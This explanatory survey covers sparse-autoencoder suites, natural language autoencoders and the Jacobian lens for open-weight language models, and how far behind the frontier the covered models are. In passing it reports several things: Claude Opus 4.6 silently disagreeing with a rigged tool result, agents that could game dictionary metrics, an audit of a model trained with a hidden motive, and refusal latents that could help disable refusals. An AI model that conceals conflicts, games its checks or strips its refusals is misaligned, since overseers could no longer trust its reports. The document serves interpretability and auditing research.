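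For the safety data, the team looked for safety-related latents that its existing examples never activated. A language model wrote new prompts for those latents, and the team kept the ones that activated the intended latent. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 4,000 of these prompts and 4,000 real examples gave nearly the same accuracy as fine-tuning on 120,000 real examples (78.75%). Accuracy was higher than with untargeted synthetic data only because the model refused fewer harmless requests (20.5% instead of 36%). The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 20% to 24%.

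The work on language switching had the strongest comparisons. During fine-tuning, the team added a loss that grows when latents for an unwanted language become more active than usual. This method had the lowest switching rate in 11 of 12 cases, which covered two Qwen3 models, three languages and two training set sizes. The advantage was sometimes small. With the larger training set, the share of Qwen3 8B replies with stray Chinese fell from 0.96% to 0.66%, compared with 0.70% for both alternatives. The effects on general ability were mixed, and the 8B model scored about two points lower on a test of general knowledge.

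The team picked the language latents by comparing their average activity across languages. Using a difference-in-means direction for each language in the same loss would show whether the dictionary was needed.

Repetition required a different approach. Suppressing the latents active in endless loops could damage normal answers, because the same latents are active when a model rightly repeats something, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. The team had earlier tried steering models toward better answers for reinforcement learning, but steering couldn't supply correct reasoning and could make the text less fluent. So the team used steering to produce bad answers instead. It amplified the repetition latents while generating one answer in each sampled group, and the model learned to avoid the result. In all three models tested, which had 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, repetition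 fell much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The team didn't test whether repetitive answers made without a dictionary, for example by a program that copies a sentence repeatedly, would have worked as well.

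## How far behind the strongest open models were the models with suites?

When each of the four best-known suites came out, the strongest open-weight model had 13 to 51 times as many parameters as the largest model in that suite. By December 2026, the strongest open model was about 80 times as large as the largest model with a known suite. Parameter counts exaggerate the gap in some ways, but test scores and dates also show a wide one, and it was no smaller when a suite came out soon after its model.

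### Size

The frontier gap is how far a covered model was behind the strongest open-weight model on the day its suite came out. Gemma Scope came out on 31 July 2024, eight days after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3.1 405B had 45 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, whose suite came out only 34 days after the model. It had 156 times as many as Gemma 2 2B, whose suite came out on the same day as the model.

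The short delay and the large gap may partly have the same cause. A small model takes less compute to run and needs fewer and narrower dictionaries, so a team that wants to publish a suite quickly has a reason to choose one.

Llama 3.1 405B was probably still the strongest open model when Llama Scope came out on 27 October 2024. It was 51 times as large as the 8B model that the suite covers. (Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, released that September, came close to it on many tests. Measured against that model, the ratio would be only 9.)

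The strongest open model is harder to name for 19 December 2025, the date of Gemma Scope 2. The candidates include Kimi K2 Thinking, with a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) also counts among the strongest of its time GLM-4.7, a 355-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that month. These models were 13 to 37 times as large as Gemma 3 27B.

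*Recent open weights model launches* (2026), a post by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, came out on 30 April, the same day as Qwen-Scope. It ranks Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro joint first among open models. Each has a trillion parameters, about 29 times as many as the largest model in Qwen-Scope.

| Suite | Largest covered model | Strongest open model | Ratio of total parameters | Ratio of active parameters | Release-to-suite delay |
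| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope, July 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 405B | 45 | 45 | 34 days |
| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Probably Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 51 | 96 days |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.2 or GLM-4.7 | 13–37 | 1.2–1.4 | 263–293 days |
| Qwen-Scope, April 2026 | Qwen3.5 35B | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro | 29 | 1.2–1.6 (against Qwen3.5 27B) | 61–73 days |

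The strongest open models since 2025 have all been mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, on any one token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters on each token, while Qwen3.5 27B, a dense model, uses all 27 billion. Measured by active parameters, the gap had nearly closed by the end of 2025. The inactive parameters still matter because different tokens use different experts and anyone who runs the model has to store them all.

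The gap is also small if we count only the numbers that a residual-stream dictionary has to reproduce. Qwen3.5 27B has 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, according to *Qwen-Scope*. GLM-5, Z.ai's flagship from February 2026, has 78 layers and a stream of 6,144 numbers, according to Raschka. GLM-5 has about 28 times as many total parameters, but only 1.5 times as many residual-stream numbers per token, summed across all layers.

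### Test scores

For the 2024 suites, we can compare the models using their developers' own scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B got 85.2% right, Gemma 2 9B got 71.3% and Llama 3.1 8B got 66.7%. Each small model therefore made about twice as many mistakes as the large one.

MMLU is now too easy to separate the best models, so an index that combines several harder tests is more useful for 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 54 in April 2026, while the best open model a year earlier had scored 22. Gemma 3 27B came out in March 2025, so it can't have scored more than 22 and was at least 32 points behind by the time Qwen-Scope appeared. The gap was smaller when Gemma 3's own suite came out in December 2025, probably about 20 points or more, since GLM-4.7 led the open models in January 2026 with 42.

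The comparison looks very different without Chinese models. According to Artificial Analysis, all of the top ten open models in April 2026 came from Chinese laboratories, and the two best from elsewhere were Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. One of those two had a suite by 4 May, the narrow one from Light of Baldr.

### Measuring the gap in time

A gap of 20 points is hard to picture, so it helps to convert scores into time. We find the date when some open model first reached the covered model's score, then count the days from that date to the suite. The result splits into two parts:

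$$\text{time gap} = \underbrace{(\text{suite} - \text{model})}_{\text{release-to-suite delay}} + \underbrace{(\text{model} - \text{first open model with that score})}_{\text{lag at release}}$$

Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.7% on MMLU. The best of Meta's first LLaMA models had scored 63.4%, and Llama 2 70B, released on 18 July 2023 with a score of 68.9%, appears to have been the first open model to exceed 66.7%. Llama 3.1 8B came out 371 days after Llama 2 70B, and Llama Scope followed 96 days after that. The time gap is therefore 467 days, or about 15 months.

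Almost four fifths of that gap existed before the Fudan group could have started work. An open model had reached the same MMLU score a year before the release of the model its suite covers.

The exact number depends on the test. Differences in how developers run MMLU can change a score by about a point, and Llama 2 70B passed the mark by only 2.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B was also much better at programming than Llama 2 70B, so a coding test would give a different date.

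For the later suites, the time gap was at least as long as the wait for the suite, provided that the covered model was not ahead of every other open model when it came out. The gap was therefore at least 263 days for Gemma 3 27B and at least 61 days for Qwen3.5 35B. The same wait leaves a model further behind when the best open score is rising quickly. That score rose by 32 points in the year to April 2026, or about 2.7 points a month, so a model that started level with the leaders would have been about 24 points behind after nine months.

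Comparisons over several years need one scale for all the models, which the usual indexes don't provide. The top score among open models on Artificial Analysis's index fell from 54 in April 2026 (Kimi K2.6) to 51 in June (GLM-5.2) and 46 in October (Kimi K3.1 Pro) because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests with harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical model to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. Two models that were never run on the same test can then be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs.

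Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis's separate index for comparisons over time to measure how far open models trail closed ones. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the gap at almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and at two to three and a half months by mid-2026, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about four months. The choice of tests also matters. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to an index based mostly on private test material, the gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. None of these figures include models that laboratories have not released. Still, on most counts the strongest open models trailed the closed ones by much less than the 15 months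 between Llama 3.1 8B and the open frontier.

### The gap at the end of 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the company promised to release the weights by 27 July. Moonshot published the weights and a technical report at 11 p.m. on 27 July, according to *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

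Moonshot released the weights of another large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, and Amazon released Ergo, which has about 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. On 3 December, Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open models and Ergo first among American open models.

The largest model with a known suite is still Qwen3.5 35B, so the ratio of total parameters has risen from 29 to 80 since April. Kimi K3.1 Pro also uses about 104 billion parameters per token, more than three times as many as Gemma 4 31B, which uses the most of any model with a known suite. The gap in active parameters had almost closed in April but has reopened.

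No dictionary for Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo appears to be public. Ergo is only a few days old, so the lack of one means little. But Kimi K3 was released 131 days ago, which is longer than the wait for Llama Scope. Neuronpedia listed no Kimi model in mid-October. It listed DeepSeek V4 Flash, but none of its SAE releases is named after that model, which may be listed for one of the site's other tools.

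Newer small models do get dictionaries. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a more recent Qwen model, with 40,960 latents per layer. Its maker built it to choose latents for training a small helper model that drafts text for the large one. Each SAE was trained on 110 million tokens, all from programming, which is about a seventieth of what Google used for most of Gemma Scope. The extra training on code seems to have made the SAEs worse on the model's written reasoning, because an earlier version trained on 50 million tokens does better there. This is a suite by the usual definition, but it would be a poor starting point for a general study of the model.

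Few people can run the largest models, even with the weights. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Gemma 2 9B takes up less than 20 gigabytes at 16 bits.

### One layer near the frontier

Goodfire's two SAEs for DeepSeek R1 are the main exception to this pattern. R1 was among the strongest open models when the SAEs came out. Its lag at release was close to zero, so the time gap was only the three months or so that Goodfire took to release the SAEs, a fifth of the gap for Llama 3.1 8B.

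The tradeoff was limited coverage, since both SAEs use activations from the same layer. Goodfire also expected that most independent researchers would be unable to run R1, so it uploaded databases of the passages that activate each latent most strongly. Anyone can use these to see what the latents respond to, but changing a latent and observing the effect still requires running the model.

Kimi K2 Thinking was also close to the frontier, but Goodfire covered only one layer and doesn't seem to have published the dictionary. Outsiders therefore had dictionaries for every layer only if they used a model far behind the frontier, and for a model near it they had just one layer.

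### Are small models good stand-ins?

The gap matters less for developing methods, because researchers can work them out on a small model and then apply them to large ones. Goodfire points out that Anthropic deliberately worked out the basic techniques on a toy model, and those techniques later worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. It is less clear that facts about a small model also hold for large ones. The two-step reasoning circuits in Gemma 2 2B resemble those in Claude, but they cover only one simple kind of behaviour.

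R1 gives some evidence that results from one model may not carry over to another. Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its reply, but steering R1 worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this stock opening as part of the prompt.

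R1 also responded differently from ordinary models to strong steering. If researchers keep amplifying a latent for dogs in an ordinary model, it writes more and more about dogs until the text stops making sense. With some latents, R1 instead returned to its original behaviour first and became incoherent only at higher strengths. Goodfire guesses that R1 has learned to detect and correct errors in its reasoning. If so, a method for suppressing dishonest answers could work on a small chat model and fail on a reasoning model.

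Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically, and R1 differs in both size and training from the models the company had worked on earlier. The small Llama model used for the Fudan group's Llama Scope R1 dictionaries would help show whether size or training is responsible. If it shows the same effects, the cause is probably the reasoning training, and a small model would be a good stand-in for R1.

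Much of a model's skill at agentic work, in which it uses tools over many steps, can come from the last stage of training. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task and making some changes to its attention layers, while keeping the same number of parameters. 问舟 reports that Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions, put Kimi K3 an estimated 0.9% above the average model and Kimi K3.1 Pro 5.1% above. For running commands without errors, the score rose from 4.5% below average to 7.9% above. Most of *Qwen-Scope* leaves out the last stage of training, and Google trained the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 on conversations rather than on long sessions with tools.

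The models also differ in architecture. In mixture-of-experts models, Qwen-Scope's residual-stream SAEs capture the experts' combined output but not each expert's contribution. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token.

A less obvious change in Kimi K3 affects the residual stream itself. The model lets later layers choose how much to take from earlier ones, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains. With $o_k$ for the output of an earlier part of the network, the input to layer ℓ is roughly

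$$x_\ell = \sum_{k<\ell} \alpha_{k \to \ell}\; o_k$$

where a standard transformer has $\alpha = 1$ everywhere. (To save computation, Kimi K3 groups its layers into blocks and chooses among the blocks.) Neighbouring layers may then read quite different mixtures, so "the residual stream at layer 20" no longer has one obvious meaning. Attribution graphs depend on the simple sum. A researcher could record the weights on one prompt and hold them constant, as people already do with attention patterns, but the graph would then leave out why the model chose those weights. None of the models in the four suites can be used to practise on this design.

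The newer small models are closer to the large ones in their attention layers. Three quarters of the attention layers in Kimi K3 save compute by keeping a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every earlier token. Qwen3.5 has a similar mixture of attention layers, according to Raschka, so researchers can study that part of the design with Qwen-Scope.

The strongest argument against relying on small models is that some behaviours appear only with scale, so they can't be studied in models that lack them. The best evidence from the suites is the planning study, in which only the largest Qwen3 model reliably chose "an". Artificial Analysis also found recently that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 34% of a set of scientific research tasks on the command line, while most open models completed less than 10%.

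But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of scale, since the larger and newer models were also trained differently. Size alone is an unreliable guide to performance, as the 196-billion-parameter Step 3.5 Flash slightly outperformed the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 in the benchmarks Raschka reviewed. The planning study also found planning latents in 4B and 8B models that often failed the task, so a small model can contain parts of a mechanism without performing the behaviour reliably. It is safer to say that the covered models lack some behaviours than that those behaviours require a certain size.

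Results from a small model are therefore best treated as hypotheses about a large one, and some would be fairly easy to check. The signal for unknown names in Gemma 2 is a single direction at one depth, so a dictionary for one well-chosen layer might be enough to look for it in a model like R1. A circuit such as the one from Dallas to Austin runs through many layers, so looking for its counterpart in a frontier model requires dictionaries for more than one layer.

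## What could shorten the wait?

A developer could remove most of the wait by training a basic suite before releasing a model, which would take very little computing compared with training the model. Reusing old dictionaries helps less. Small teams can already train dictionaries for every layer within weeks, but they check little of what they publish. Since mid-2026, researchers have also had two tools for reading activations without a dictionary. People outside Anthropic had one working on new models two days after the tool was released.

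### Reusing base-model dictionaries on chat models

Developers usually make a chat model by training a pre-trained base model further. If both versions represent concepts along nearly the same directions, one set of dictionaries can work for both.

Lieberum and colleagues tested dictionaries trained on the base model on 1,024 replies by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. These dictionaries nearly matched chat-trained ones on delta loss but not on fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Delta loss is averaged over all tokens, and a feature that controls whether the model refuses may affect predictions at only a few of them. A dictionary could miss such a feature with little effect on delta loss, so FVU is the safer guide for studying refusals.

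The comparison also favored the base dictionaries, because Lieberum and colleagues had trained the chat dictionaries on ordinary documents wrapped in conversation markers. Training on real chats would probably have produced better chat dictionaries.

He et al. ran all 64 of their residual-stream SAEs for the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 4,000 conversations with the chat version and saw significant damage only at the last layer. At layer 15, loss rose less on the chat model than on the base model, but this is weak evidence for transfer because the base model's figure comes from a different kind of text and the test included no chat-trained SAEs. The base SAEs are usable on the chat model, but chat-trained ones might still be better.

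Dictionaries trained on a base model don't always work on its chat version. Gemma 4 E4B's base dictionaries failed completely on the chat model until Tawfeek trained them further. Measuring FVU on a few chats before relying on a dictionary trained on another model would catch a failure like that.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues' standard method was to start each chat dictionary from its base counterpart and train it further. This made training converge faster and reach the intended sparsity more reliably. Because each chat latent began as a particular base latent, researchers can also compare the two to see what fine-tuning changed.

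Reusing an existing suite saves a second round of training, but somebody still has to train the first suite. The savings could be larger between successive versions of a model. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so a suite for K3 might have been a good starting point for a K3.1 Pro suite, but nobody made one for K3.

### Releasing the suite with the model

A developer can release a model and its suite on the same day, as Google did with Gemma 2 2B. This is difficult because the model's weights keep changing until shortly before release, and the dictionaries have to fit the final version. The developer could train the dictionaries on a late checkpoint, then train them briefly on the final version, much as McDougall and colleagues did for chat models.

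Computing cost is a weak objection to a basic suite. A standard transformer layer with vectors of *d* numbers has about 12*d*² parameters, and a dictionary eight times as wide as the vector has 16*d*². Per parameter and token, training takes about six operations and running the model takes two. If the developer trains the model on 8 trillion tokens and one residual-stream dictionary per layer on 8 billion, the extra cost is

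$$\left(\frac{16}{12} + \frac{2}{6}\right) \times \frac{8 \times 10^{9}}{8 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.17\%$$

of the compute used to train the model. Gemma Scope cost far more because Google trained several sites, widths and sparsity levels. A developer could publish the basic set on release day and add the rest later.

Staff time may be harder to find. The Gemma Scope paper lists ten authors and, in its acknowledgements, 29 other people, including staff who connected the release to Gemma and Hugging Face. A company in a hurry to release a model has little reason to delay it for a suite, and Google DeepMind has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

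Developers may also worry about misuse, since a latent that controls refusals could help someone turn refusals off. Goodfire removed harmful latents before releasing its Llama dictionaries. It argued in 2024 that open dictionaries for the leading open models added no meaningful risk in areas such as biological weapons, because the models weren't capable enough. That argument gets weaker as open models improve. But anyone with the weights can already compute a steering vector from a few examples, so withholding the dictionaries would give limited protection.

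The main benefit to a developer of releasing a suite is free research on its own model. McDougall and colleagues say that the quality of outside work with the first Gemma Scope encouraged them to make a second. A developer may also want dictionaries for its own use. Alibaba, for example, used them to reduce unwanted language switching. Once a developer has paid for the dictionaries, publishing them costs little more. Internal use seems a stronger incentive than goodwill towards outside researchers, though a company might equally keep a useful tool to itself.

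### Small teams and automated work

The two all-layer sets for Gemma 4 show that outsiders can work quickly. Better shared software should help them. For example, Anthropic's circuit-tracing library once supported only selected models. According to Neuronpedia, it now works with any model in Transformers, the most common library for running open models. Users still have to supply the transcoders.

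Quality checks vary a great deal. Kruger tested labels for only about 0.1% of each Gemma 4 31B dictionary, and most failed. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* reports an FVU of 0.06 to 0.23 across the 64 layers, along with a functional test using the small helper model. Masking the 1,000 latents most associated with code cut the large model's acceptance rate for the helper's drafted text by 18.3%, while masking random latents had almost no effect. The random control makes this good evidence that the chosen latents matter for writing code, but the test provides little evidence about the others.

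AI models could take over more of this work. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a language model trained to label a latent from its decoder direction alone. The researchers insert the direction into the model's activations while it reads a fixed prompt, and the model writes a description. The model needs no example passages, so it might label rare latents that never activate in a sample of text. A person would still need some passages to check the label.

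AI coding agents seem well suited to adapting code, launching training runs and comparing results, because a program can compute L0, FVU and delta loss. But an agent told to improve those scores could produce a poor dictionary that scores well. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries do nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Using agents would therefore make checking more important, and checking is already the weakest part of the independent releases. In a Neuronpedia blog post, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) ask the site's volunteer contributors to use AI as "the copilot, not the director".

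### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic on 7 May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes an activation *h* and writes a short text *z*. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average error:

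$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

The reconstructor (AR) learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer (AV) learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several texts for the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, training was unstable and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5, after reading a passage, guessed what a model would be thinking about at the end of it. The finished NLAs have an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4.

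A comment in a forum discussion of *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists four open models with published NLAs: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Both Gemma models were about 14 months old by then, and the other two were between 17 and 20 months old. They waited that long mostly because the method hadn't been invented yet. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, so a team with the code could plausibly have an NLA within a week or so of a similar model's release. Outsiders have already repeated the method. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA for a Qwen model that was trained on a fifth as much data as Anthropic's and reached an FVU of 0.30, compared with Anthropic's 0.25.

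An NLA may also keep working after light fine-tuning. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues reused NLAs on fine-tuned models without retraining the NLAs, and quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. Verbalizers made for the original models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

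The best evidence that NLAs are useful comes from an auditing game of the kind Lindsey and colleagues recommend. An AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, without seeing its training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs gave no reliable advantage. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network revealed the hidden motive, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not.

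The most serious limit of NLAs is that their output includes fabricated claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the model's input text, and more training didn't reduce it. The output usually got the general theme right but often got details wrong, so they advise reading it for themes and checking important claims by other means.

The training goal may explain this. A text only has to distinguish one activation from others, and a false statement can do that. For a passage about Korean history, for example, naming the wrong king still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes classified the same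 activations better than the descriptions did.

NLAs are also slow because they generate about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. And each NLA covers only one layer, so it can't show how the model combines information across layers.

Dictionaries can fill that last gap. In one test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum that equals 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph then drawn from SAE latents showed that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's.

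### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens takes much less compute because it requires no training. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic announced on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

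Suppose a researcher changes the residual stream slightly at layer ℓ and token *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that token and later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this effect for small changes. On a single prompt, it mixes the activation's general meaning with its role in that particular text. The researchers therefore average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

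$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

An activation can be read by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's own output step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, the highest-scoring words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

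The result is a kind of dictionary with one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The directions need no separate labeling, but a concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own in the basic version. According to the paper, the readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the lens only approximately captures the set of things the model is ready to put into words. The researchers report that most of what a model represents lies outside that set, and that a model can still write fluently when they suppress the set.

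Fitting a lens takes little time. *Anthropic's J-lens* reports that fitting one on 100 prompts took 40 minutes on a single L4, a modest data-centre processor. The noise falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so using 1,000 prompts would cut it to about a third of its level at 100.

Coverage grew quickly as a result. In the first week, Neuronpedia offered ready-made lenses for 36 open models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama. By 8 July, two days after the announcement, one developer had posted *jspace lenses*, a set for five models, including Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.6 27B. Gemma 4 E4B had been released 97 days earlier, but the method had been public for only two of those days.

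Another outside set, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, covers DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has about 280 billion parameters, eight times as many as the largest model with a known suite. The maker used only 25 prompts per model, so these readings are probably noisier than Anthropic's.

### Is a suite still a good marker of readiness?

The lack of a suite limited researchers more in 2024 than it does now. They could still train probes or patch activations, but they generally had to know what they were looking for. Now they can use a Jacobian lens or an NLA to look for things they didn't anticipate, even in a model with no dictionaries.

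| | Suite | NLA | Jacobian lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work for each model | Train at least one dictionary per layer | Train two language models | Average derivatives over prompts |
| Layers covered | All | One | All, but noisy in the first third |
| Output | Active latents, which need labels | A few short paragraphs | A ranked list of words |
| Traces steps between layers | Yes, with transcoders | No | Not by itself |
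| Main weakness | Unstable latents, missing features | False claims | Mostly single-word concepts |

Outsiders still have to wait for a suite with transcoders before they can draw attribution graphs. The release of a residual-stream suite is now a weaker marker of when research can start, because the lens offers a quick first look at the same layers. Recording separate dates for a model's first lens, first NLA and first set of transcoders would be more informative than treating the suite as the start of all research.

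Downloadable files are safer than a hosted service. Goodfire retired its SAE demo and API in February 2026, about 14 months after it opened the API for Llama 3.3 70B. People who had downloaded the dictionaries could carry on, but anyone who had built experiments on the service had to move them. Neuronpedia's free NLA service by default allows 120 requests an hour with up to 16 tokens each, or at most 1,920 activations an hour, according to Lin and Chanin. Anthropic has published the NLA weights and training code, so people with enough hardware can avoid that limit.

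The new tools help least with the largest models. Training an NLA for Kimi K3.1 Pro would require reinforcement learning on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, plus a second, shortened copy. A lens would need far less compute, but calculating derivatives through the model takes more memory than running it, and few outside groups can even run it.
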